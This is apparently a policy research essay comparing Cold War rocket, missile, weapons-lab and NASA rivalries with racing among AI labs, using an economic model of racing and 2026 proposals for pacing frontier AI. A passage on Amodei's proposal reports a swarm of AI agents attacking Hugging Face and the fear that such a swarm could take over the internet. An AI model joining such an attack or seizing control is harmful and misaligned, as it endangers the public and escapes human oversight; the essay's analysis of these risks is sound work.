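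Siddiqi says this was because a test stand of that size would have been very expensive and Korolev would not accept a first flight much later than that of the Saturn V, the American Moon rocket. Kuznetsov's engines were not all tested individually either. The plan was to pick six from each batch, fire two, and clear the other four for flight if both passed.

For 1964, Korolev's bureau, Kuznetsov's bureau and the regional council responsible for many of the factories together asked for 118 million rubles and received 52 million. Chelomei's growing share of the space budget may have contributed to the shortfall, but the defense ministry's indifference to the N1 moon rocket probably mattered more. Test equipment was also scarce. Kuznetsov struggled to get time at the country's best site for testing rocket engines because Glushko's missile engines took up most of it.

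The N1 flew in February 1969, July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972, and failed each time while the first stage was still burning. The July 1969 explosion destroyed one of the two launch pads, according to Smithsonian Magazine, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. Vladimir Vakhnichenko, one of the rocket's senior engineers, later blamed the lack of a ground test. Soviet engineers were used to finding faults by flying a missile 40 or 50 times, but the N1 was too large for that. A test stand still would not have caught every fault, such as the unexpected gas flows around the base that made the third N1 roll out of control.

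Korolev's team skipped a test to save time, even though the damage from a failure fell largely on its own program. An AI team would have less reason to test, because people outside the project could suffer most of the harm. It also might not discover its mistake for months, whereas a rocket's builders know something is wrong when it explodes.

Siddiqi notes that the Soviet atomic bomb project also had almost unlimited resources and no real internal competition until at least the late 1950s. Its scientists, working under Beria, hurried anyway because Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible.

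### Thor and Jupiter

American officials had trouble choosing between teams too. In late 1955, the Defense Department approved two missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. The political scientist Michael Armacost later wrote a book about them and the politics of weapons innovation. The Army designed and built Jupiter (Trefz, *Book Review*), but the Air Force won the right to operate it. In November 1956, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson limited the Army's own ground-to-ground missiles to a range of 200 miles (Time, *The Big Miss in Missiles*). The Army kept developing Jupiter even though it could not use the missile.

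In August 1957, Wilson told a three-man committee to merge the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter into one missile. Two of the three members ran the rival programs. Time expected the merger in October. Meanwhile, supporters of the two programs were fighting in public. *U.S. Missile Programme*, a newspaper report from that October, quotes an Air Force lobby group calling the Army's methods a "hand-made, hand-loaded, hand-fired muzzleloader approach".

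The committee had not settled on one missile when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4. In November, Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, ordered both into production. The United States deployed 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, and retired all of them by the end of 1963.

The Soviet threat explains why the country wanted such a missile quickly, but not why it built two. Buying two could have been reasonable insurance if the designs had been very different. *The Great Missile Hoax*, published in the Air Force lobby's Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that a second program is worth having if it offers a competitive technical approach, as the Air Force's backup intercontinental missile did, and otherwise wastes money and scarce engineers. The magazine was not neutral, since it wanted Jupiter canceled, but the rule is sensible. Two earlier missiles, the Air Force's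 Matador and the Navy's Regulus, had nearly the same range, speed and explosive power, yet Time put their cost at $200 million each.

The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter used close versions of the same engine, so each team's tests could have helped the other. In late 1957, pump failures destroyed two Jupiters, and the Army stopped flying until it had a fix. Nobody made the Air Force act on the fault, and it kept testing Thors without recalling them for the same repair. In August 1958, a Thor carrying the first American Moon probe exploded after what appears to have been a similar failure.

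The comparison with a merged AI project is limited because the Army and the Air Force were permanent institutions with their own budgets and supporters in Congress. New teams inside an AI project would have less protection, at least until they built up similar support.

### A second weapons laboratory

The United States deliberately created a competitor for Los Alamos. The Soviet bomb and the Korean War had produced an "urgent need to accelerate" work on the hydrogen bomb, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022). The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow, so he wanted a second laboratory. Los Alamos's director, Norris Bradbury, apparently believed Teller was trying to create competition for him, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Atomic Energy Commission resisted until Teller won over powerful people in the military and Congress. The new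 laboratory opened in Livermore, California, on September 2, 1952.

Livermore opened too late to speed up the first hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos tested two months later. Livermore's first test, in March 1953, was so weak that it left part of the tower holding the device standing.

Livermore probably sped up the development of smaller warheads. In 1956, Teller promised the Navy a light, powerful warhead for a submarine missile, while Los Alamos was more cautious. His promise helped persuade the Navy to drop its partnership with the Army on Jupiter and build Polaris, which went to sea in 1960. In her doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis observes that the two laboratories had essentially identical missions but adopted different strategies. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) reports her later argument that their rivalry played an essential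 part in the emergence of intercontinental missiles.

In the 1960s, inspectors found that a safety mechanism in the Polaris warhead could stick and might have stopped most warheads of one version from exploding. Rivalry may have encouraged Livermore to promise too much, but the fault can't be blamed on rivalry alone, because the United States had suspended nuclear tests from late 1958 to 1961.

The United States funded both Los Alamos and Livermore because of the Soviet threat, yet their scientists often measured themselves against each other. Bartman (2023), writing for Los Alamos, repeats a Livermore scientist's joke from the late 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." The two laboratories now collaborate more than they compete. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and each laboratory has since helped check the other's weapons.

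This case is the most encouraging because two expert teams with the same owner now look for each other's mistakes. But they started doing so in earnest after the Cold War, when there were few new warheads to compete for. A merged AI project would probably face a Chinese competitor and have several models a year for its teams to compete over.

### Google combines its laboratories

Google had two leading AI groups until 2023, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain's researchers had helped invent the transformer, and Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Both groups needed the company's chips to train their own large language models, PaLM at Google and Chinchilla at DeepMind.

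On April 20, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged its Brain and DeepMind teams into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis told his staff that they needed to work "with greater speed" and simplify how they made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). He also promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but slowing down was not one of the merger's aims.

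The merger seems to have reduced duplication. The combined group focused mainly on one family of models, Gemini, and released the first of them that December. Nobody outside Google can say how much computing power this saved or how much the teams still compete for chips. Google might have released Gemini at about the same time without the merger.

Google's merger of its AI laboratories did not reduce racing between companies. Google merged them to compete better with OpenAI, and its Gemini 3 Pro later prompted Altman's "code red". Ending the internal contest freed people and chips for competition with other companies. A government that merged the American labs to beat China would be doing something similar on a larger scale.

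The analogy is weaker for a merger of separate companies. Google had owned both Brain and DeepMind for nine years, so it did not have to buy out shareholders or reconcile firms that had competed for the same customers. Google also faced competitors that could take its business within months, while a merged project would have no such domestic rival.

### How an owner can restrain its teams

The power to cancel a project is useful, but Soviet and American leaders often did not use it because they lacked either the knowledge to judge the competing claims or the will to disappoint the loser's friends. Soviet leaders did cancel the R-56 in 1964, but Wilson did not cancel Jupiter when he could have. In 1966, the Soviet government began requiring a detailed technical plan before a designer could take a new weapon to the top leadership. An official history credits the rule with preventing excessive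 spending. However, Brezhnev later decided to buy missiles from both Chelomei and Yangel, so the requirement did not make the political choice much easier.

A scare from abroad makes cancellation even harder. Wilson's attempt to merge the Thor and Jupiter missile programs failed after Sputnik, because an official who cancels a missile just after the enemy has demonstrated a better one will be blamed for any later shortage. If a Chinese lab released a startling model, the director of a merged AI project might likewise give two hurried teams everything they asked for.

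The director could also reduce the harm to a team that loses. Livermore kept its funding after its first tests failed, while a Soviet bureau that lost a big contract might have had little other funding. Gan's formula was written for separate companies, but it gives a rough estimate of the effect. His threshold for a month's delay is 5 percent for two labs, with 60 percent of the total value going to the winner. If the contested share fell to 20 percent, the threshold would drop to 2 percent. To reduce that share, the director could guarantee each team its staff and most of its chips for several years, whichever model the project chose.

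What the teams have to do to win also matters. If the director gives the next large training run to whichever team first reaches a certain score, both will be tempted to test less. If a separate group has to approve each model first, a team gains less from rushing. That group would need its own chips, or it could be left waiting for them, as Kuznetsov waited for equipment that his rival's engines occupied. It would also need the authority to make every team fix a fault that one of them had found, which would have helped the Air Force in 1958.

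The project might do better to have a second team look for faults in the first team's model instead of building a competing one. The second team's budget would not depend on replacing the first team's model. Officials ignored Glushko's warnings about the N1 partly because he stood to gain from its cancellation, and they would have less excuse to ignore a team with no such stake. But the second team would still report to the project's director, and a director under orders to beat China could overrule it.

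## What did the creation of NASA do to the space race?

In 1958 the United States moved several space programs from its armed services to a single new civilian agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). It did so during a contest with the Soviet Union, so the case resembles a merger of AI labs under the threat of a foreign rival. If such a merger moves racing pressure elsewhere, rivalry among the American programs should have fallen after 1958 and the race with Moscow should have intensified. Both happened, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

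### Rivals without much of a race

The armed services had competed over satellites since the 1940s. *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson, 2005) recounts that the Navy proposed joint studies in March 1946 and the Army Air Forces turned it down. General Curtis LeMay then ordered a separate report with a three-week deadline. *Invitation to Struggle*, Day's history of relations between the military and civilian programs, suggests that LeMay wanted to claim the field before the Navy could.

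By 1957 the Navy was building Vanguard, the official American scientific satellite, and the rocket to launch it. The Army had Wernher von Braun's team of rocket engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. The White House had forbidden the Army to develop satellites, but JPL secretly began building one. The Air Force was working on a reconnaissance satellite and studying piloted rocket planes that could spy or drop bombs. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research body founded in 1915, worked with the Air Force on experimental aircraft but had no satellite.

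None of them was moving very fast. In July 1956 the Air Force gave its reconnaissance satellite $3 million, less than a tenth of what full development required. The services cared more about who would own the work than how soon it would be done. Day finds that Air Force leaders showed little enthusiasm for military satellites as long as neither the Army nor the Navy was developing one.

President Eisenhower also held the rival programs back. He wanted a scientific satellite to fly first, to establish that satellites could legally pass over other countries before the United States launched spy satellites. His officials chose Vanguard partly because its rocket was not directly connected to a weapon. In mid-1956 the White House received an estimate that the Army could have a satellite ready by January 1957 for another $2 million to $5 million, but officials again refused to let the Army try.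 Eisenhower could restrain the programs without merging them because he did not think being first was worth much.

### The scramble after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Six days later the Air Force combined its rocket-plane studies into a single project, Dyna-Soar. By the end of October, the Army had proposed its own reconnaissance satellite. According to Invention & Technology's *Mercury Rising*, von Braun also proposed a crewed flight called Project Adam, which was meant to lead eventually to rockets that carried troops around the world. In December the Air Force created a Directorate of Astronautics, but civilian officials made it revoke the order three days later.

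The Army got permission on November 8 to attempt a launch. Vanguard exploded on national television on December 6, and the Army put Explorer 1 into orbit eight weeks later. In this case the contest between countries intensified the domestic one, because a foreign success gave the American services something worth competing for.

Eisenhower suspected the military services of using the crisis to expand their roles. In February 1958 he put their space programs under a new Pentagon office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). At first he saw no need for a separate civilian agency because he thought it would duplicate the Pentagon's work. But his science adviser, James Killian, worried that the military would neglect civilian scientists, and Vice President Richard Nixon argued that a civilian program would do more for the country's standing abroad. On March 5 Eisenhower approved a plan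 to build a civilian agency around NACA.

Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on July 16, and Eisenhower signed it on July 29. The act gave the new agency control of American space activities, except those mainly connected with weapons, military operations or defense, and left the president to settle disputes. According to NASA's history of its origins, the agency opened on October 1 with 8,240 staff, 8,000 of them from NACA, and a budget of about $340 million.

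| Program | Previous owner | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | Navy | Moved to NASA in November 1958 |
| Pioneer Moon probes | ARPA | Moved to NASA in November 1958 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Army | Moved to NASA in December 1958, except for its weapons work |
| Saturn rocket | Army, under ARPA | Moved to NASA in late 1959 |
| Von Braun's team | Army | Moved to NASA by July 1960 |
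| Corona reconnaissance satellite | Air Force | Put under CIA control in February 1958 |
| Other military satellites | ARPA | Returned to the armed services from September 1959 |
| Dyna-Soar | Air Force | Stayed with the Air Force; canceled in December 1963 |

The merger ended an Air Force project called Man-in-Space-Soonest. *Birth of NASA*, a chapter of the agency's official history of its first crewed program, says the Air Force asked in July 1958 for $106.6 million to put a man in orbit by June 1960. ARPA's director refused because Eisenhower saw no valid military role in human spaceflight. In August, Eisenhower gave the job of human spaceflight to NASA.

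It's hard to tell whether creating NASA slowed the United States down. An early NASA estimate put the first crewed orbital flights between April and September 1960, but John Glenn did not reach orbit until February 1962. The Air Force had warned that with only $50 million for the first year, its own first flight would be delayed until late 1961 or early 1962.

### How far did American rivalry fall?

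The Army lost its space program, and only NASA flew American astronauts in the 1960s. NASA and ARPA planned the first crewed program through a joint panel on which NASA held six of the eight seats. The official history reproduced by American Spacecraft says that other teams' plans might have worked equally well, but that the country could afford only one. The United States therefore avoided the overlapping Moon projects that Soviet designers ran a few years later.

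The transfers were slow and unfriendly. The Army fought them in the press, according to NASA's account, and at the start of 1959 the Pentagon was still refusing to release von Braun's team. The team joined NASA almost two years after Eisenhower signed the Space Act. A similar delay could be serious in AI, where the best model usually stays ahead for only a few weeks.

The Air Force and NASA then became rivals. In December 1958 their officials met to discuss the upper stages that carry a payload into orbit after the main rocket burns out. NASA described its planned Vega stage, but the Air Force did not mention Agena B, which would do a similar job. NASA canceled Vega a year later, after the duplication had cost $16 million. Congress had set up a liaison committee in the Space Act to prevent such waste, but the committee failed because the Air Force kept part of its program secret.

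The Air Force also seemed ready to take over NASA. In an April 1960 letter that leaked from its headquarters, its chief of staff, General Thomas White, wrote that NASA might eventually be combined with the military. White told Congress the following March that he had only been urging his staff to cooperate, and President Kennedy publicly ruled out putting NASA under the Pentagon. But in late 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed moving management of Gemini, NASA's two-person spacecraft, to the Defense Department. NASA's administrator, James Webb, resisted partly because the Moon landing depended on Gemini, and McNamara settled for a joint planning board.

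Some of the conflict moved inside the Pentagon. Erickson finds far more tension between McNamara and the Air Force, which wanted its own astronauts, than between NASA and the Defense Department. McNamara canceled the Air Force's crewed Dyna-Soar project in 1963, and the Nixon administration canceled the next one in 1969.

Most of these disputes were over money and missions. The official histories don't describe an American team skipping a test to beat another American team, and Day finds that the military and civilian programs cooperated remarkably well at the working level. Consolidation reduced domestic rivalry, especially over human spaceflight. But outside the months after Sputnik, that rivalry had not put much pressure on anyone's schedule, so the merger had less racing to remove than you would expect from the number of competing programs.

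### Spending took off after Gagarin

NASA's budget is a rough measure of the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the 1962 budget covers the first full year after Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $0.15 billion | 0.2% |
| 1960 | $0.40 billion | 0.4% |
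| 1961 | $0.74 billion | 0.8% |
| 1962 | $1.26 billion | 1.2% |
| 1963 | $2.55 billion | 2.3% |
| 1964 | $4.17 billion | 3.5% |
| 1965 | $5.09 billion | 4.3% |
| 1966 | $5.93 billion | 4.4% |

Spending grew fivefold in the first two years of the table, but from a very low base and partly because NASA took over programs that other agencies had paid for. It then grew another eightfold by 1966.

Consolidating the American space program in NASA was not enough to start a race to the Moon under Eisenhower. He told Republican leaders in February 1958 that he would rather have a good missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". He did not order a crash program even after a Soviet probe hit the Moon in September 1959. In late 1960 his advisers estimated that a crewed landing could cost $26 billion to $38 billion, and he declined to approve one. In his last budget, he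 proposed about $1.1 billion for NASA and questioned whether Americans should fly in space after Mercury, the first crewed program.

Kennedy did not start the race immediately either. In March 1961 he approved more money for large rockets but put off a decision on Apollo, then a plan for a spacecraft that might fly around the Moon. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Within a week an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. On April 20 Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program that the United States could win, and on May 25 he proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. His request for NASA's next budget rose to almost $1.8 billion.

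Kennedy's advisers favored the Moon partly because a landing needed a much larger rocket than either country had, which made the Soviet lead in existing rockets less important. Webb and McNamara recommended the project to him as "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviets justified the cost.

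NASA already existed when Kennedy took office, so its creation can't have caused his change of course in those two months. Gagarin's flight and the failure in Cuba explain the timing better. NASA did let him act quickly, because it had von Braun's team, the Saturn rockets and early studies of Apollo in one agency. Without it, a president determined to beat the Soviets could have given the job to the Air Force, though he might have found it harder to present the effort as peaceful.

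Simply comparing the years before and after 1958 would also attribute some of Sputnik's effects to the merger, because Sputnik led to both the merger and much of the political demand for a larger space program. The same problem would probably arise with AI, since a government is most likely to merge its labs after a foreign breakthrough that would have intensified the race anyway.

The Soviet decisions don't suggest that NASA's creation provoked Moscow. Soviet engineers were already planning larger satellites, Moon probes and human flights in 1958. Their government didn't commit to a crewed Moon landing until 1964, six years after the Space Act, and if that decision was a response to anything American, it was a response to Apollo.

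### Kennedy's offer of a joint landing

Kennedy also tried to get out of the race. When he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, he suggested a joint Moon mission, but Khrushchev would not agree without progress on disarmament. Kennedy repeated the proposal publicly at the United Nations on September 20, 1963. By then the two governments had signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, and Apollo's cost was drawing criticism in the United States.

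Khrushchev did not formally accept. He said in October that his country had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon, which was roughly true, since he had not yet approved a landing. Kennedy replied that he would not bet on Soviet intentions and that the American program should continue. Neither side could check what the other intended, so even an accurate statement from Moscow gave Washington little reason to slow down.

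A president who controlled the whole American lunar effort could at least make such an offer, which the head of one company among several could not do. But some of NASA's supporters did not want to share the landing, and Congress barred the agency from spending money on a joint one without congressional consent. Kennedy told Webb on November 12 to work on proposals for cooperation, but Kennedy was assassinated ten days later, and Johnson did not pursue a joint landing very far. Khrushchev's son later said that his father had been coming around to the idea, but nobody can confirm that he would have agreed.

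### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The race contributed to a fatal accident in each country within three months of each other. On January 27, 1967, fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their Apollo spacecraft during a countdown rehearsal on the launch pad. The sealed cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure and a lot of material that burned easily in it. The hatch opened inward, and the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket was unfueled, so no rescue team was standing by.

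NASA's review board never identified the exact source of the fire but considered an electrical fault the most likely. It found poor design and workmanship, and noted that 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding when NASA received the spacecraft. It wrote that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". The board did not name the schedule as the cause, but Gene Kranz, who led NASA's flight controllers, recalled in his memoirs telling them that they had all been "too gung ho about the schedule".

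Haste helps explain why NASA accepted an unfinished spacecraft and kept modifying it at the launch site, but it explains the use of pure oxygen less well. NASA had used it on every crewed flight since 1961 because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, and years without a fire had made the danger easy to overlook.

Soyuz 1 is a clearer case of a launch that went ahead despite warnings. By April 1967 the Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. All three earlier uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had gone badly. The first craft lost control in orbit, the second test ended in an explosion on the launch pad, and the third craft came back with a hole burned in its heat shield. Soviet officials still approved a flight in which two crewed craft would meet in orbit.

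Vladimir Komarov took off first, on April 23. One of his solar panels failed to open, so the controllers canceled the second launch and ordered him to return. His main parachute did not come out, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. People in the program have described strong political pressure for a new success. Historians of the program doubt the popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults and that Gagarin tried to take Komarov's place. It rests largely on one former KGB officer's memories.

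By 1967 NASA had no domestic competitor for the Moon, while the Soviet bureaus were still competing for missions. Both countries flew, or prepared to fly, people in spacecraft that weren't ready. Two accidents are too few to show that consolidation made no difference to safety. NASA did test-fire the complete first stage of its Moon rocket on the ground, which the builders of the Soviet N1 never did. But ending domestic competition did not protect NASA from schedule pressure once the president had set a public deadline for beating a foreign rival.

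The pauses that followed were also similar. NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968, about 20 months after the fire, and the Soviet Union waited 18 months. Those were long delays in the middle of a race, but both countries kept testing without crews, so they lost less time than that. Like OpenAI in 2026, they became willing to wait only after an accident.

In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket. It changed its plans mainly because the lunar lander was late, but American intelligence had also warned that a Soviet crew might fly around the Moon first. On the rocket's previous flight, in April, two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. NASA's engineers thought they had fixed the engines, and the Apollo 8 flight succeeded.

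### Differences from AI

Space had almost no commercial market in 1958, so when the Army lost von Braun's team, no customers were waiting to pay someone else to replace it. The government also already owned or funded most of what it was merging. AI labs have private owners, and an outsider could win their customers. NASA's creation therefore probably makes ending domestic competition look easier than it would be in AI.

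A Moon landing was also a visible goal, so both governments would know when one of them had reached it. NASA's spending began to fall in fiscal year 1967, once the most expensive development work had peaked. AI has no comparable endpoint, and a merged project's rival might not know when the project had passed a milestone.

NASA worked mostly in public. Its launches appeared on television, and its review board published a detailed report on the Apollo fire about ten weeks later. The Soviet public learned little about the faults in Soyuz for decades. An AI project that hid its models and test results from spies would be closer to the Soviet program in this respect. Outsiders would have less chance to object before an accident or learn from it afterward.

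The Soviet Union had already put three Sputniks into orbit before Congress passed the Space Act, so merging American space programs into NASA could do little more to provoke a race. China's position is less clear, since it does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. NASA's creation is good evidence that a government can consolidate its programs without immediately racing harder, as the United States did under Eisenhower. It is much weaker evidence of how a foreign government that had not yet decided to race would react.

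## Can racing between labs be reduced without merging them?

Before NASA existed, Eisenhower held back the armed services' satellite programs without merging them. Restraining separate AI labs would be harder because their private owners stand to gain a lot from coming first.

In Gan's model, labs refuse to wait because they are competing for commercial leadership and because of the hazard externality. A measure that changes neither may still make AI safer, but it won't make the labs more willing to wait.

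### What each measure would change

A common rule could limit every lab to using the same share of its compute for capability research. This deals with both problems, because whoever sets the share can take into account the danger to all the labs. A cap on the compute used in any one training run would be easier to check, but labs could still race to do more runs below the cap or to get more out of each run.

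Gan's illustrative figures for three labs allow a rough comparison with other measures.

| Measure | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the best common rule | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| The prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter | 8.4% | 48.7% |
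| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Every lab publishes its findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |
| The best common rule binds every lab | 0.06% | 6% |

In this example, a lab that slows down alone achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three labs. Its rivals also slow somewhat, but they might not in a real market. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

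Outside audits mostly affect how much safety work a lab does. In the model, if audits pushed every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 percent to 25 percent, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous to them. The risk would still be 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the labs did the same safety work under a common speed limit. The model ignores what labs earn from customers during the takeoff, so it probably exaggerates how much compute they would move to capability research. But it gives good reason to doubt that audits alone would slow anyone down. Audits may be more useful for checking that labs obey a speed limit.

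Under safety-case licensing, a lab needs permission to train or release a more dangerous model. To get it, the lab presents a safety case, which is organized evidence that the model is safe enough. The AI Futures Project describes a version in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group guesses this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan uses that guess to set up his model, so his results can't confirm it.

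Under licensing, skipping a test would save no time if the lab then failed its review, so labs would compete partly by producing evidence. However, the first lab to win approval would still gain an advantage, and every lab would press the assessors to decide quickly. The assessors would often know less about a model than its developers. Licensing would also tend to slow labs most when their models were most dangerous. In Gan's two-country example, that timing backfired when the foreign follower had no such limit.

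The labs could shrink the prize for winning by agreeing in advance to share profits. For example, whichever lab came out ahead could pay the others part of its winnings. Gan doesn't model such a contract, but equal sharing would have much the same effect as a prize that doesn't depend on speed, which lowers the risk to 12 percent. That seems a large reduction for a measure that doesn't limit speed. The risk would stay above the common rule's 6 percent because each lab would still ignore the danger it posed to the others. Profit sharing also depends on the labs competing for money, and their leaders may care as much about prestige or about controlling how the world uses AI.

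Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both the contest and the hazard externality. No lab could get ahead, and any lab that sped up research would speed it up for everyone, so it would have to take the whole danger into account. In practice, a lab that delayed publication would have a head start until it published, and most labs would withhold some findings. Published findings would also reach Chinese developers, an effect that Gan leaves out. If those developers depend heavily on American ideas, open publication would give away much of the American lead to reduce racing at home.

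OpenAI promises in its charter's "assist clause" to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building AGI first (quoted in full in Felstead (2026), *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader would have one less rival at the most dangerous moment, and might also gain OpenAI's chips and staff. But Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define a value-aligned project or say how to judge whether one is close. OpenAI would presumably make both judgments about a competitor, when it might think its own project was just as close. The clause also does nothing to slow the race before a project gets close. It might even make the lead slightly more attractive to other labs,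 since the leader would get OpenAI's help.

### The labs ask for a way to slow down

In 2026 the labs' staff began asking for a common rule, or at least the means to create one. Willison dates their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to July 28 and counts 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

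The blogger thezvi emphasizes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter does not call for a slowdown now. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later. They also described every company and every country as under intense competitive pressure, without taking a side on whether the race is mainly domestic or foreign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman spoke the next day of a "need" to slow AI, and summarizes the industry as agreeing that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

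On September 3, state legislators called on the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators had sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

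The most detailed proposal came nine days later, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could behave like "a fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to reveal how dangerous ones would behave, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

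His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

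Only the second and third steps would limit speed, and Anthropic committed itself to the first. That is understandable, since a lab that slows alone achieves little, but it means the commitment did not weaken Anthropic's position in the race.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model is broadly consistent with this, if every lab obeys a common rule and there is no foreign competitor. A one-year delay under that rule lowers the risk to 47 percent, and we calculate from his formulas that a two-year delay would lower it to about 25 percent.

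### The replies

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would ease competition for customers, but the labs would still be racing to build models that outsiders couldn't see, like the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

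Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Other critics doubted that the labs could restrain themselves. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas the evaluators have no such backing. He also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator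 for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended,
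- an internal team that makes sure the controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews what the others find.

The companies also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. It sets no limit on how fast the labs develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. Making the four layers compulsory would not change that. The Accord could still lower the risk by improving safety work, and its auditors could check whether labs comply with a speed limit if Congress passed one.

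Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, proposed a second accord in an opinion piece for Townhall. Under it, each lab would devote at least 75 percent of its compute to serving businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that frontier developers now use less than 40 percent of their compute to run models for users, and says Meta has already pledged to devote most of its compute to serving people.

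Thayer mainly wants cures for diseases, but his proposal would also limit how fast labs could advance AI capabilities. If a lab spent 5 percent of its compute on safety, it would have at most 20 percent left for capability research. We calculate that in Gan's model, this would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to about 23.5 and lower the risk from 75 percent to about 63 percent. The gain is modest but more than the Accord offers on speed, and the labs would earn money from the customers they served.

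In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His proposals had moved from coordination among labs towards a law binding all of them, the approach that Gan's results better support.

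### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A law would also avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement between labs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how a joint pause could violate it.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026, has not made an agreement with a competitor, even if public pressure influenced it. The legal risk begins when one lab promises to stop if another does.

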